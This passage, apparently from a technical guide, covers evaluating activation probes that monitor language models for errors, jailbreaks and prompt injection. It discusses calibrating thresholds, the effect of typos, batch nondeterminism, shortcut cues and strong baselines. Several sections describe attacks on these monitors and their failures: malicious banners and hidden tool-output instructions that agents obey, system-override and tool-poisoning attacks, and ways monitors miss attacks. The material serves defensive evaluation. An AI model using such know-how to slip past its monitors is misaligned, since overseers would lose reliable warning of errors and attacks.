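Since the probe does well on familiar data and token probabilities hold up better elsewhere, Stacey and colleagues combined them in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an answer's activation lies from the training activations, using the Mahalanobis distance, and ranks that distance among those of the training examples. If r is the rank and N the number of training examples, then R = r/(N + 1) runs from near 0 for the most familiar answers to near 1 for the least familiar. The combined uncertainty is

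U = (1 − W) × U_probe + W × U_token

where W = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and W = 1 otherwise. Both uncertainties are ranks rather than raw scores, so that they are on the same scale. With 1,800 training examples, an answer whose distance ranks 540th has R = 0.30. Its token-probability rank gets a weight of 0.8 and its probe rank a weight of 0.2. Past the midpoint the method ignores the probe.

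On short answers from Llama, the method scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on the nine other datasets. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as token probabilities alone. So the method protects against large shifts by no longer relying on the probe, which is sensible but means the probe adds nothing in those settings. With Gemma, the method scored slightly below the baseline in the nine-dataset setting, at 0.61 against 0.64.

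The method performs poorly on long answers, where token probabilities are no better than chance. It lowered the familiar-data score on these answers from 0.32 to 0.20 with Llama, and from 0.32 to 0.03 with Gemma. It also needs the whole test set to rank the scores. A live service that handles one answer at a time would have to rank each answer against stored scores, which Stacey and colleagues did not test.

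#### A fixed threshold on new data

PRR and AUROC measure only how well a monitor ranks answers, but an operator uses a fixed threshold, and new data can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) discusses this problem for jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on curated harmless prompts may give a very different rate on real user traffic. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar problem for hallucination probes, which are closer to uncertainty probes than jailbreak detectors are. Their default threshold is further off under transfer.

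Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how large the error can be. In one test, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Gao set thresholds for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, but two activation-based monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. These are safety monitors, but the same could happen with any score that has a threshold.

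Gao also gives the smallest number of examples needed to support a threshold. To apply the argument to an uncertainty monitor, a tester collects n right answers and sets the threshold at the highest risk score among them. The chance that the true false positive rate is above 5% is then at most 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 59. For a false positive rate of 1%, the same calculation requires 299 right answers. The calculation holds only if the answers are independent and come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will be used on, and it doesn't guarantee how many wrong answers the monitor will catch.

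The tester should also say whether a rate is per answer or per conversation. If each right answer has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a conversation with ten right answers has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Ordinary typing

Language models usually understand text with typos, but a probe may be less reliable on it, because a typo can change the activations the probe reads even when the model's answer stays the same. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how typos affect activations in three open models, and then how they affect a probe that detects prompt injection and other malicious messages.

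The activation test replaced letters in 100 prompts with their neighbours on the keyboard. At the changed token, the activation vector turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. By comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B typically differ by only about 35 degrees. But the effect faded quickly and was below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later.

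Even a rotation this large changes a linear probe's score only to the extent that it moves the activation along w. If an activation of length 10 turns by 50 degrees, its tip moves by about 8.5. Movement in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.13, but if a fifth of the movement is along w, the score changes by 1.7. Because the angle alone doesn't determine the change in score, the tester has to measure the scores.

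David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reading the last token of the user's message. The training messages came from 29 public datasets that together contain 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious. For the test, they added up to five small errors to each message, such as a typo in the last word, a stray capital letter, or a full stop in place of the final question mark. The errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per message.

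| | Clean messages | Messages with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detected at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the probe missed 26 of every 1,000 malicious messages without typos and 146 of every 1,000 with typos. The median malicious message kept almost the same score, but one in twenty dropped by about 0.5 or more on the 0-to-1 scale. The AUROC barely moved because the malicious message still scored higher in most pairs of malicious and harmless messages, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would probably have dismissed the problem.

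David and colleagues reset the threshold for the messages with typos, so the false positive rate is 1% in both columns. Adjusting the threshold therefore can't repair the loss. Testers of a deployed monitor should also report the result at the original threshold, since an operator won't reset it each time a user makes a typo.

#### Reading a few tokens later

The loss came mainly from reading activations only at the last token. A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe's 12.0, while probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5. They lost more when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, far more than most people make. Probes that weighted some tokens more heavily or took maximum scores then lost just under 4 points, but a probe that averaged all tokens equally lost 16.8, more than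 the single-token probe's 6.9.

For a probe that reads only one token, David and colleagues tried retraining on messages with random typos. This raised detection on the typo bundle from 85.4% to 93.8%, so about 30% of the loss remained. A second repair worked better because the effect of typos fades over later tokens. The system added about 30 neutral tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of them, and then discarded them so that they didn't affect the model's answer. A probe trained at this new position detected 98.65% of malicious messages with typos and 99.26% of those without. The extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and between 71 and 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

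The repair might work for an uncertainty monitor that reads the last token of the question, because a typo near the end would affect it in the same way. Nobody has shown this yet, and the added text might change how well the activation predicts errors. A monitor that reads the answer, which is farther from the typo, may need the repair less.

Testing the effect of typos is also harder for an uncertainty monitor than for a prompt-injection monitor. A malicious message with a typo is normally still malicious, but a question with a typo can get a different answer. David and colleagues asked another language model to compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and altered prompts. This second model judged that both responses showed the same understanding of the request in 94.6% of pairs, but that they were substantively the same in only 76.6%. Half of the pairs had typos in every second word, and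 most of the differences arose in that half. A tester of an uncertainty monitor must therefore grade every answer again after adding typos. Otherwise, a monitor that correctly raises its score for a newly wrong answer could appear to give a false alarm.

New datasets hurt even this probe's performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets from training, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design, without any typos added.

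#### Typos and statements of fact

The closest evidence on uncertainty monitors comes from probes that separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on statements altered with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. Unlike David and colleagues, they trained new probes on each altered version, so the probes could adapt to the altered text. If a probe still did worse, the activations themselves must have separated true from false less clearly.

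On simple factual statements, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell steadily as the text became more surprising to the model. Translating the statements into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC more than the added surprise would predict, while negating them barely lowered it. Statements from an exam benchmark lost separability just as fast when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly, so a good exam score did not make the probe more robust.

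This differs from ProbeDrift, where probes trained on each dataset could still find the information. The results probably differ because Stacey and colleagues moved between natural datasets, while Haller and colleagues deliberately damaged the text. If so, training a probe on a new subject should recover most of the performance it lost there, while training it on badly typed text would recover less.

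Haller and colleagues also tested a method without a probe, in which they asked the model whether a statement was true and read the probabilities of "true" and "false". On the simple statements, its AUROC fell faster than the probes' did as the text became more unusual. In ProbeDrift, the token-probability baseline stayed at 0.57 because Stacey and colleagues changed only the probe's training data. Typos change the model's input and can affect token probabilities too, so an operator shouldn't take that constant score as evidence that the baseline is robust to typos. A tester should measure the probe and the baseline on the same mistyped questions.

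### Server arithmetic

A model can compute slightly different activations when given the same question twice. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batch sizes are the main reason repeated prompts get different outputs.

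The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A different batch size can make the graphics processor split a long sum differently, which changes the rounding. Many servers also use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that takes half the memory of the 32-bit standard but keeps fewer digits, so rounding errors are larger.

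In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested how much this affects probes, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages, each under one configuration, and evaluated them under the others. For last-layer probes, Khatri also compared the verdicts on each example between two runs.

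When the probe read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When it read the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed. Nearly all of these changes occurred where the two runs had produced different text. Where their sampled tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, against 0.15% where they matched. A rounding difference can decide between two almost equally likely words, and the model then continues from a different word. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in about a quarter of cases.

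The rounding itself thus had very little effect on the probes' verdicts, which changed because of the new text. For an uncertainty monitor, a changed verdict may be correct, because the new text may give a different answer. If the first run gives the right year and the second a wrong one, the risk score should rise.

#### Agreement on individual answers

Average accuracy hides most of these changes because new mistakes cancel out corrected ones. At the twentieth token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points. In Khatri's data, the changes were almost evenly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

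This matters for an attack test because testers often count successes one answer at a time. Suppose a tester runs a thousand questions, applies an attack, runs them again, and counts each answer that lost its flag. At Khatri's rate, about 14 answers would lose their flag even without an attack. The tester can find this background rate by running the unattacked questions twice under the real service's conditions and comparing the verdicts one by one.

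The tester can also remove much of the noise. In the 32-bit format, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, though this may not hold on other hardware. LMSYS describes software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. A system can also save the answer's text and run it through the model again under fixed settings before the probe reads it. Capital One's monitor already runs the text through the model a second time, so it might need only the fixed settings. The tester should still test under the service's normal settings, because an attacker will face those.

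Khatri's rates are probably lower than an uncertainty monitor's would be. Sentiment and spam are easy to recognise, so most examples score far from the threshold, while the scores of right and wrong answers overlap much more. Khatri's batches were also small compared with those of a commercial service.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in fp16 (another 16-bit format), failed altogether. Some activations were too large for fp16 to represent, and the model returned "not a number" in place of most values. In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns false. A monitor that flags scores above a threshold would then let every answer through, so the tester should check how the monitor handles invalid scores.

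#### When the operator changes the model

Operators also change the model, and a probe trained on the old version may not work on the new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained several safety monitors on a base model and then updated the model without retraining the monitors. The monitors mostly kept working after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made them unreliable, though the effect varied greatly between monitors. Probes for private information degraded most, while those that predict refusals were fairly stable.

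*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 8 to 10 points. Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired the affected monitors without new labels. Both studies concern safety monitors, but the same problem can affect any probe, because fine-tuning can move the activations while w stays fixed. A baseline is therefore valid only for the model version on which it was measured, and a new one is needed after fine-tuning.

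### The baseline table

Before the attack phase, the tester freezes and records the model version, probe, threshold, grader and server settings. The tester then runs the monitor on ordinary questions, repeats the run, and adds one ordinary change at a time. The table below shows possible results for the bank's monitor, using invented figures. Every row uses the original threshold and newly graded answers. The last column gives the hidden errors of a token-probability baseline whose threshold produces the same false positive rate on ordinary questions.

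| Condition | Wrong answers per 1,000 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Verdicts changed from first row | Hidden errors per 1,000 | Hidden errors with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 100 | 0.60 | 0.27 | – | 40 | 45 |
| Same questions, second run | 100 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 3% | 40 | 45 |
| Same questions with typos | 110 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 8% | 55 | 52 |
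| Same questions, harmless sentence added | 100 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 6% | 45 | 46 |
| New subject, honest documents | 150 | 0.40 | 0.35 | – | 90 | 75 |

The table includes a row with a harmless sentence because the planned attack will add a sentence to the question. The tester should compare each attack with a harmless counterpart that resembles it in length, position and subject. For an attack through a retrieved document, for example, the counterpart would be an honest document of about the same length. The table should also include a confidence interval for each rate, and the tester should check separately that the scores don't merely follow cues in the test data, such as answer length.

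If the attacker's added sentence then produces 70 hidden errors, the tester should compare that with the 45 from the harmless sentence and attribute only the additional 25 to the attack. If the token-probability baseline stays near 46 under the same attack, the sentence has probably affected something specific to the probe. If the baseline also rises to about 70, the attack may have made the model confidently wrong, and a better probe might not be enough to stop it.

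## Checking that the score tracks unreliability

The wrong answers in a test set usually differ from the right ones in other ways. They may be longer, deal with harder subjects, or come from prompts that the tester added text to. A probe that picks up one of these differences, known as shortcut cues, can reach a high AUROC without detecting whether the model can support its answer.

Red-team exercises are especially prone to this problem because the attack creates a cue. Suppose a tester plants a false document for 100 of the bank's questions, gets 100 wrong answers, and compares them with 100 right answers to questions without a planted document. A probe that reacts only to the extra document might flag 95 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, so the monitor would seem to withstand the attack. If the tester then plants accurate documents of the same length and the probe flags 95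 of 100 right answers, it is detecting planted documents rather than errors, and it could miss wrong answers that arise in other ways.

### A near-perfect score from the wrong cue

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found this problem in a probe that detects prompt injection. Their results don't measure uncertainty, but the flaw could affect any probe. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, as an agent that operates websites. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions, or trajectories, and at each step showed the model the recorded screenshot and the correct actions so far. At one step of each trajectory, they inserted a malicious instruction. In separate runs, the instruction appeared as a banner on the screenshot, text in the page's underlying structure, or text in a tool's output.

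A linear probe was trained on 48 trajectories to separate attacked steps from clean ones, then tested on 20 others. For the banners, it had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

They then changed what the banners contained, keeping the position, font and colour the same, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
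|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe gave gibberish the same high scores as malicious instructions, so most of the 0.998 probably came from having a banner full of text. The text's meaning may also have contributed, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 trajectories.

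Harmless banners reached an AUROC of 0.993 against clean steps once Li and colleagues matched them more closely to the malicious ones in colour, length and style. In an earlier control with looser matching, the figure was only 0.537, which wrongly suggested that the probe ignored harmless text. The common check of retraining the probe on shuffled labels would also have been misleading. It gave 0.492 on the test data, which rules out a probe that has memorised noise but not one that relies on a shortcut.

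#### Four numbers that beat the probe

The probe had an AUROC of 0.705 on inserted page text and 0.771 on inserted tool output. Li and colleagues compared it with a metadata baseline, a classifier that uses only facts about how each example was made. Their baseline scored 1.000 on both kinds of text from the step's position, the trajectory's length, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version.

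The last number guarantees that result, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. The perfect score therefore shows that these two sets can be separated without understanding the text. It doesn't prove that the probe relied on length, and it doesn't make the baseline a better detector, because an operator couldn't calculate that number on live traffic, where no clean version exists. When Li and colleagues inserted harmless text of roughly equal length, the probe tended to score it above the malicious text, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

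With 20 test trajectories, the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the probe may still separate malicious banners from scrambled ones moderately well. The interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of training data and banner wording. They added the controls after seeing the 0.998, used only five harmless instructions, and tested one model on one benchmark. The scrambled banners kept the punctuation and capitals of the malicious ones. They conclude that the results support neither "the probe detects malicious content" nor "the probe ignores content".

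### Shortcut cues in tests of uncertainty

An uncertainty score can appear to track unreliability when it mostly tracks answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination detectors with answer length alone on three question sets. For Mistral 7B, length had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity, a token-probability score, and 0.694 for EigenScore, which compares the activations of several sampled answers. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.89 with length, so it may have measured little else. For Llama 3.1 8B, length did worse than perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.671 against 0.784.

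The grader can strengthen this cue. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference answer, consistently marked answers of more than 100 tokens wrong, even when they were correct. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), length baselines were competitive under graders like ROUGE but came last when a language model did the grading. But grading with a language model doesn't always remove the cue, since the Mistral and Llama comparisons above already used one as judge.

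Length can also be a genuine sign of error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) defends its use on mathematics problems, where exact-match grading can't favour short answers and length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set. But in six of eight models, length lost more performance on new data than the other signals did. Signals that seem to measure meaning may also partly measure length. Counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the part that length explained. An operator may reasonably use length on ordinary traffic, but counting words needs no access to activations, and an attacker's text may change how long the answer is.

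#### What the question gives away

A probe can also learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how much uncertainty probes rely on this. They passed each question through a small sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which stores very few facts. They then trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, using only the encoder's output as input.

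| Test set | Question only | Probe on Llama's activations | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (factual questions) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects in the test | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA without two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

On the original ParaRel questions, recognising the subject was nearly enough to match the probe's score, because Llama knows some subjects much better than others. Two-choice questions provide another cue, since a guess is right half the time. When Seo and colleagues controlled for these cues, the probe's AUROC fell but its lead over the baseline grew. So the activations seem to contain information about what the model knows, though much less than an AUROC of 0.89 suggests. The leads are only rough measures of that information, partly because testing on new subjects also introduces a distribution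 shift.

### Matching right and wrong answers

Each control in the prompt-injection study has a counterpart for an uncertainty monitor.

| Prompt-injection control | Counterpart for an uncertainty monitor |
|---|---|
| Scrambled text in an identical banner | Right and wrong answers of equal length, on the same topic and in the same format |
| Harmless instruction | Right answers given after the model reads an honest document that resembles the attacker's |
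| Rectangle without text | Right answers given with an irrelevant passage in the same place |
| Four-number metadata baseline | A classifier that sees only lengths, topic, question type and whether the tester inserted text |

A tester matches answers by length by sorting them into bands and keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each. Suppose there are 80 right and 20 wrong answers of up to 20 words, and 40 right and 60 wrong ones of 21 to 40 words. Three quarters of the wrong answers are in the longer band, but only a third of the right ones are. If the tester keeps 20 of each in the shorter band and 40 of each in the longer band, two thirds of both the right and the wrong answers are in the longer band. This discards 80 of the 200 answers.

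Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched answers in this way for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Length alone then had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity still had 0.81 to 0.91. They did not test a probe, so this is evidence only about token probabilities. They made their wrong answers by having a model change a detail such as a name or a date. On a separate set of answers labelled by people, perplexity averaged only 0.584. One likely cause of the gap is that an edited answer is not what the model would normally write, so perplexity can detect the editing. Matched sets should therefore contain errors that the model makes itself.

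A tester with too few answers to discard any can instead report the AUROC within each length band. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined a dataset in which the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. Within each fifth, length alone predicted hallucination at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57, so using five bands removed most of length's predictive value. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) used four bands and found AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 for its detector. The AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of responses, but that group had only 31 examples.

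The closest match is a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because they share the same topic and difficulty. A tester can get such pairs by sampling several answers to each question. This doesn't work for a monitor that reads the last token of the question, since all answers to a question then get the same score. The tester has to pair different questions of the same topic, type and length for that design.

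Matching can also strengthen the evidence for a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe on the activations of a looped model, which runs its layers repeatedly, could predict correctness before the model stated its answer. Across all questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline using token probabilities and question features had 0.681. But when tested on 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe ranked 74% of the pairs correctly and the baseline 52%. The baseline had apparently relied on differences between questions, which pairing removes.

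### Choosing a strong baseline

How much a probe outperforms other methods depends on which methods it is compared with. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used a computer algebra system to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether changing the detail would lower the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least about 1.65, so the probe detects unstable confidence rather than wrong answers. On 135 sets, each scored by a probe trained on the others, its AUROC was 0.760.

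| Baseline | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the input tokens' vectors, before any layer processes them | 0.567 | 0.19 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 | 0.11 |
| Nine measurements combined, including entropy and prompt length | 0.705 | 0.05 |
| Fitted token entropy | 0.727 | 0.03 |

Fitted entropy is token entropy passed through a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. Studies commonly compare probes with the weaker baselines at the top of the table. That comparison would have made this probe look much more useful than it was.

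To test the probe's 0.03 lead, Mishra and colleagues redrew the 135 sets at random 10,000 times and scored both methods on the same sets each time. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.14, so the probe may be better or worse than entropy. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy caught 36% of the unstable sets and the probe caught 29%. The probe's score of 0.760 is also the best result from 28 layers, so the comparison favours the probe.

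The nine combined measurements did worse than entropy alone, even though entropy was one of them. A tester should therefore try several baselines, because the one with the most inputs may not be the strongest. The type of classifier matters too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict if Qwen3 models' long mathematical reasoning would end in a right answer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier built from decision trees, using eleven features of the text such as how often the model backtracked, had 0.77. A logistic regression on the same features did worse, so using it as the baseline would have exaggerated the probe's lead.

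Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that a lead had to be at least 0.05 to count. The probe's lead was reliably above zero but below 0.05. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so a probe with a small lead can be useful alongside a signal that is easy to compute.

Testing a combination of activations and question features takes some care, because a classifier can give the features almost no weight. This happened in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, where a first attempt put 24,576 activation values and a handful of question features into one classifier. Compressing the activations first fixed the problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) lists useful features, including question length, capitalised words, digits and whether the question mentions a year.

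Even with a strong baseline, a tester needs to check performance within groups. Mishra and colleagues tested a probe on 15 new problem sets and got an AUROC of 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two kinds of problem. The overall figure was higher because one kind was mostly unstable and got high scores as a group.

### What each result allows a tester to claim

The tester should choose the matched sets, the baselines and how far the monitor must outperform them before seeing any scores. The wording of the claim then depends on the result.

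| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, no controls | The score separates right from wrong answers in this test set | The score tracks unreliability |
| Metadata baseline equals or beats the probe | This test set can't show that the probe reads more than the metadata | The probe reads only the metadata |
| AUROC clearly above 0.5 on matched answers | The score separates right from wrong answers of the same length, topic and format | The score will hold up under attack |
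| Interval on matched answers includes 0.5 | The test found no clear separation after matching | The probe ignores correctness |
| Lead over the strongest baseline reaches the required size | Reading activations improves on the cheaper signals tested | The probe beats every cheap signal |
| Interval for the lead includes zero | The test found no clear advantage | The probe and the baseline are equally good |
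| Right answers with honest inserted text get flagged as often as wrong answers with false text | The monitor reacts to inserted text | The monitor detected the errors that the attack caused |

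## Running the test under adversarial conditions

A monitor can pass all these controls and still miss errors when someone tries to hide them. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have used an adaptive attack against a deployed uncertainty monitor. The closest work took place in laboratories. In *CORVUS*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who controls an open model can make hallucination detectors built for research, including semantic entropy probes, much less accurate. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) covers prompts tuned to disrupt scores based on token probabilities and repeated sampling, but it does not cover attacks on probes.

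An operator who wants to know how well a particular monitor works under attack has to test it. There is some evidence on how correctness probes behave during attacks, but those attacks were not designed to fool the probes.

### Tool errors under attacks that ignore the probe

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, studied AI agents that use software tools for tasks such as sending a message or making a payment. Their probes predict whether the agent's next tool call is wrong. They are uncertainty probes in a broad sense, though they predict errors in actions instead of statements.

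Three open models worked through 96 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. There were four conditions, one benign and three adversarial. Broadly, prompt injection puts malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, system override uses instructions meant to displace the operator's own, and tool poisoning tampers with the tools. A step counted as correct only if the agent's calls met the benchmark's requirements for number, order, choice of tool and arguments.

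Bhandari and Lingthep trained logistic-regression probes on benign runs only. The probes read the last layer at the last token before the tool call, and each task got its scores from a probe that had never seen that task. They compared the probes with three simpler uncertainty scores:

- Token entropy, averaged over the tokens of the tool call.
- The average log-probability of the same tokens, with the sign reversed so that higher means riskier.
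- Self-consistency, for which the model produces four versions of the step. If three of them make the same call, the uncertainty is 0.25.

The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model | Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Benign | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
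| | System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Benign | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
| | System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Benign | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
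| | System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

For Qwen2.5-14B under system override, the probe's AUROC was 0.431, which is worse than guessing. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.758 on the same steps, slightly higher than in the benign condition. The model's output probabilities therefore still indicated errors that the probe no longer detected.

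The attacks do not explain the probe's poor performance in the rest of the table. The probe trailed token entropy in all twelve rows, including the benign ones, and with Qwen2.5-7B it trailed by 0.18 even without an attack. Prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly changed the probe's AUROC with any of the models.

Bhandari and Lingthep compared the probe with three simpler scores across three models, four conditions and two metrics, making 72 comparisons. The second metric was average precision, which is high when wrong actions fill the top of the risk ranking. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Six differences remained significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override and all favouring the simpler scores. In a second analysis, which resampled the tasks,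 22 of the 72 intervals excluded zero. Six is therefore a cautious count, and the other 66 comparisons are not necessarily ties.

The cause of the collapse is unclear. The choice of layer may have contributed, since Stacey and colleagues found that last-layer probes transfer much worse than middle-layer ones. The training sets were also tiny. Most predictions came from a probe trained for a single step of a task. Each such probe had at most 77 benign tasks to learn from, because a fifth of the 96 tasks were set aside each time. A better probe might have done better, including on benign runs.

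The comparison also leaves out 311 steps at which the agent failed to make a required tool call. All of these are errors, but without a tool call there are no tokens from which to compute entropy. An operator who relied on token entropy would need a separate rule to detect missing tool calls.

The attacks in this study aimed to change what the agent did. Nobody adjusted them after seeing the probe's scores, and nothing suggests that the attacker knew about a probe. The study therefore tests the probe under the distribution shift that an attack happens to cause, not against an adaptive attacker. Someone trying to hide errors from the probe might do more damage than the table shows, and might also find a way to lower token entropy. Bhandari and Lingthep did not set a threshold, so nobody can calculate a hidden-error rate from their results. They warn against extending the results to hallucinations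 in ordinary text.

#### Detecting an attack and detecting an error

An agent can read a malicious instruction, ignore it and act correctly, and it can make a mistake when nobody is attacking. A probe that detects attacks therefore measures something different from one that detects errors, even if both have a high AUROC on the same test set.

Suppose a tester pools 100 answers given without an attack, 10 of them wrong, with 100 answers given under attack, 60 of them wrong. A probe that detects only the attack gives every attacked answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. Its AUROC over all 200 answers looks respectable at 0.77 because most of the wrong answers are in the attacked half, but its AUROC within either half is 0.5.

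Bhandari and Lingthep avoided this problem by calculating the AUROC separately for each condition. Their result for Qwen2.5-14B shows why the distinction matters. They point out that activations may carry information about the attack while the score still ranks wrong actions below right ones. An operator may also want an attack detector to help find the poisoned document or compromised account, but it can't replace an uncertainty monitor.

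### Setting up a test aimed at the monitor

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. This guidance concerns safeguards against misuse, and no title on AISI's list of research posts up to 23 November 2026 mentions uncertainty monitors. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI staff co-wrote, works through a hypothetical red-team exercise in more detail, and much of its advice carries over to uncertainty monitors.

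#### Fix the monitor and its requirement

The tester starts with the frozen monitor and the baseline table, then adds a pass/fail requirement. For the bank, this might be no more than 60 hidden errors per thousand questions when an outsider can edit one document. Writing the limit down before the test prevents a later argument about whether 75 is acceptable.

Testers have to start with the deployed threshold, because that result describes the real service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving a red team extra advantages, such as looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the red team can. For an uncertainty monitor, this would mean raising the risk score at which it flags an answer. Testers can run this as a second condition and report it in its own row of the results.

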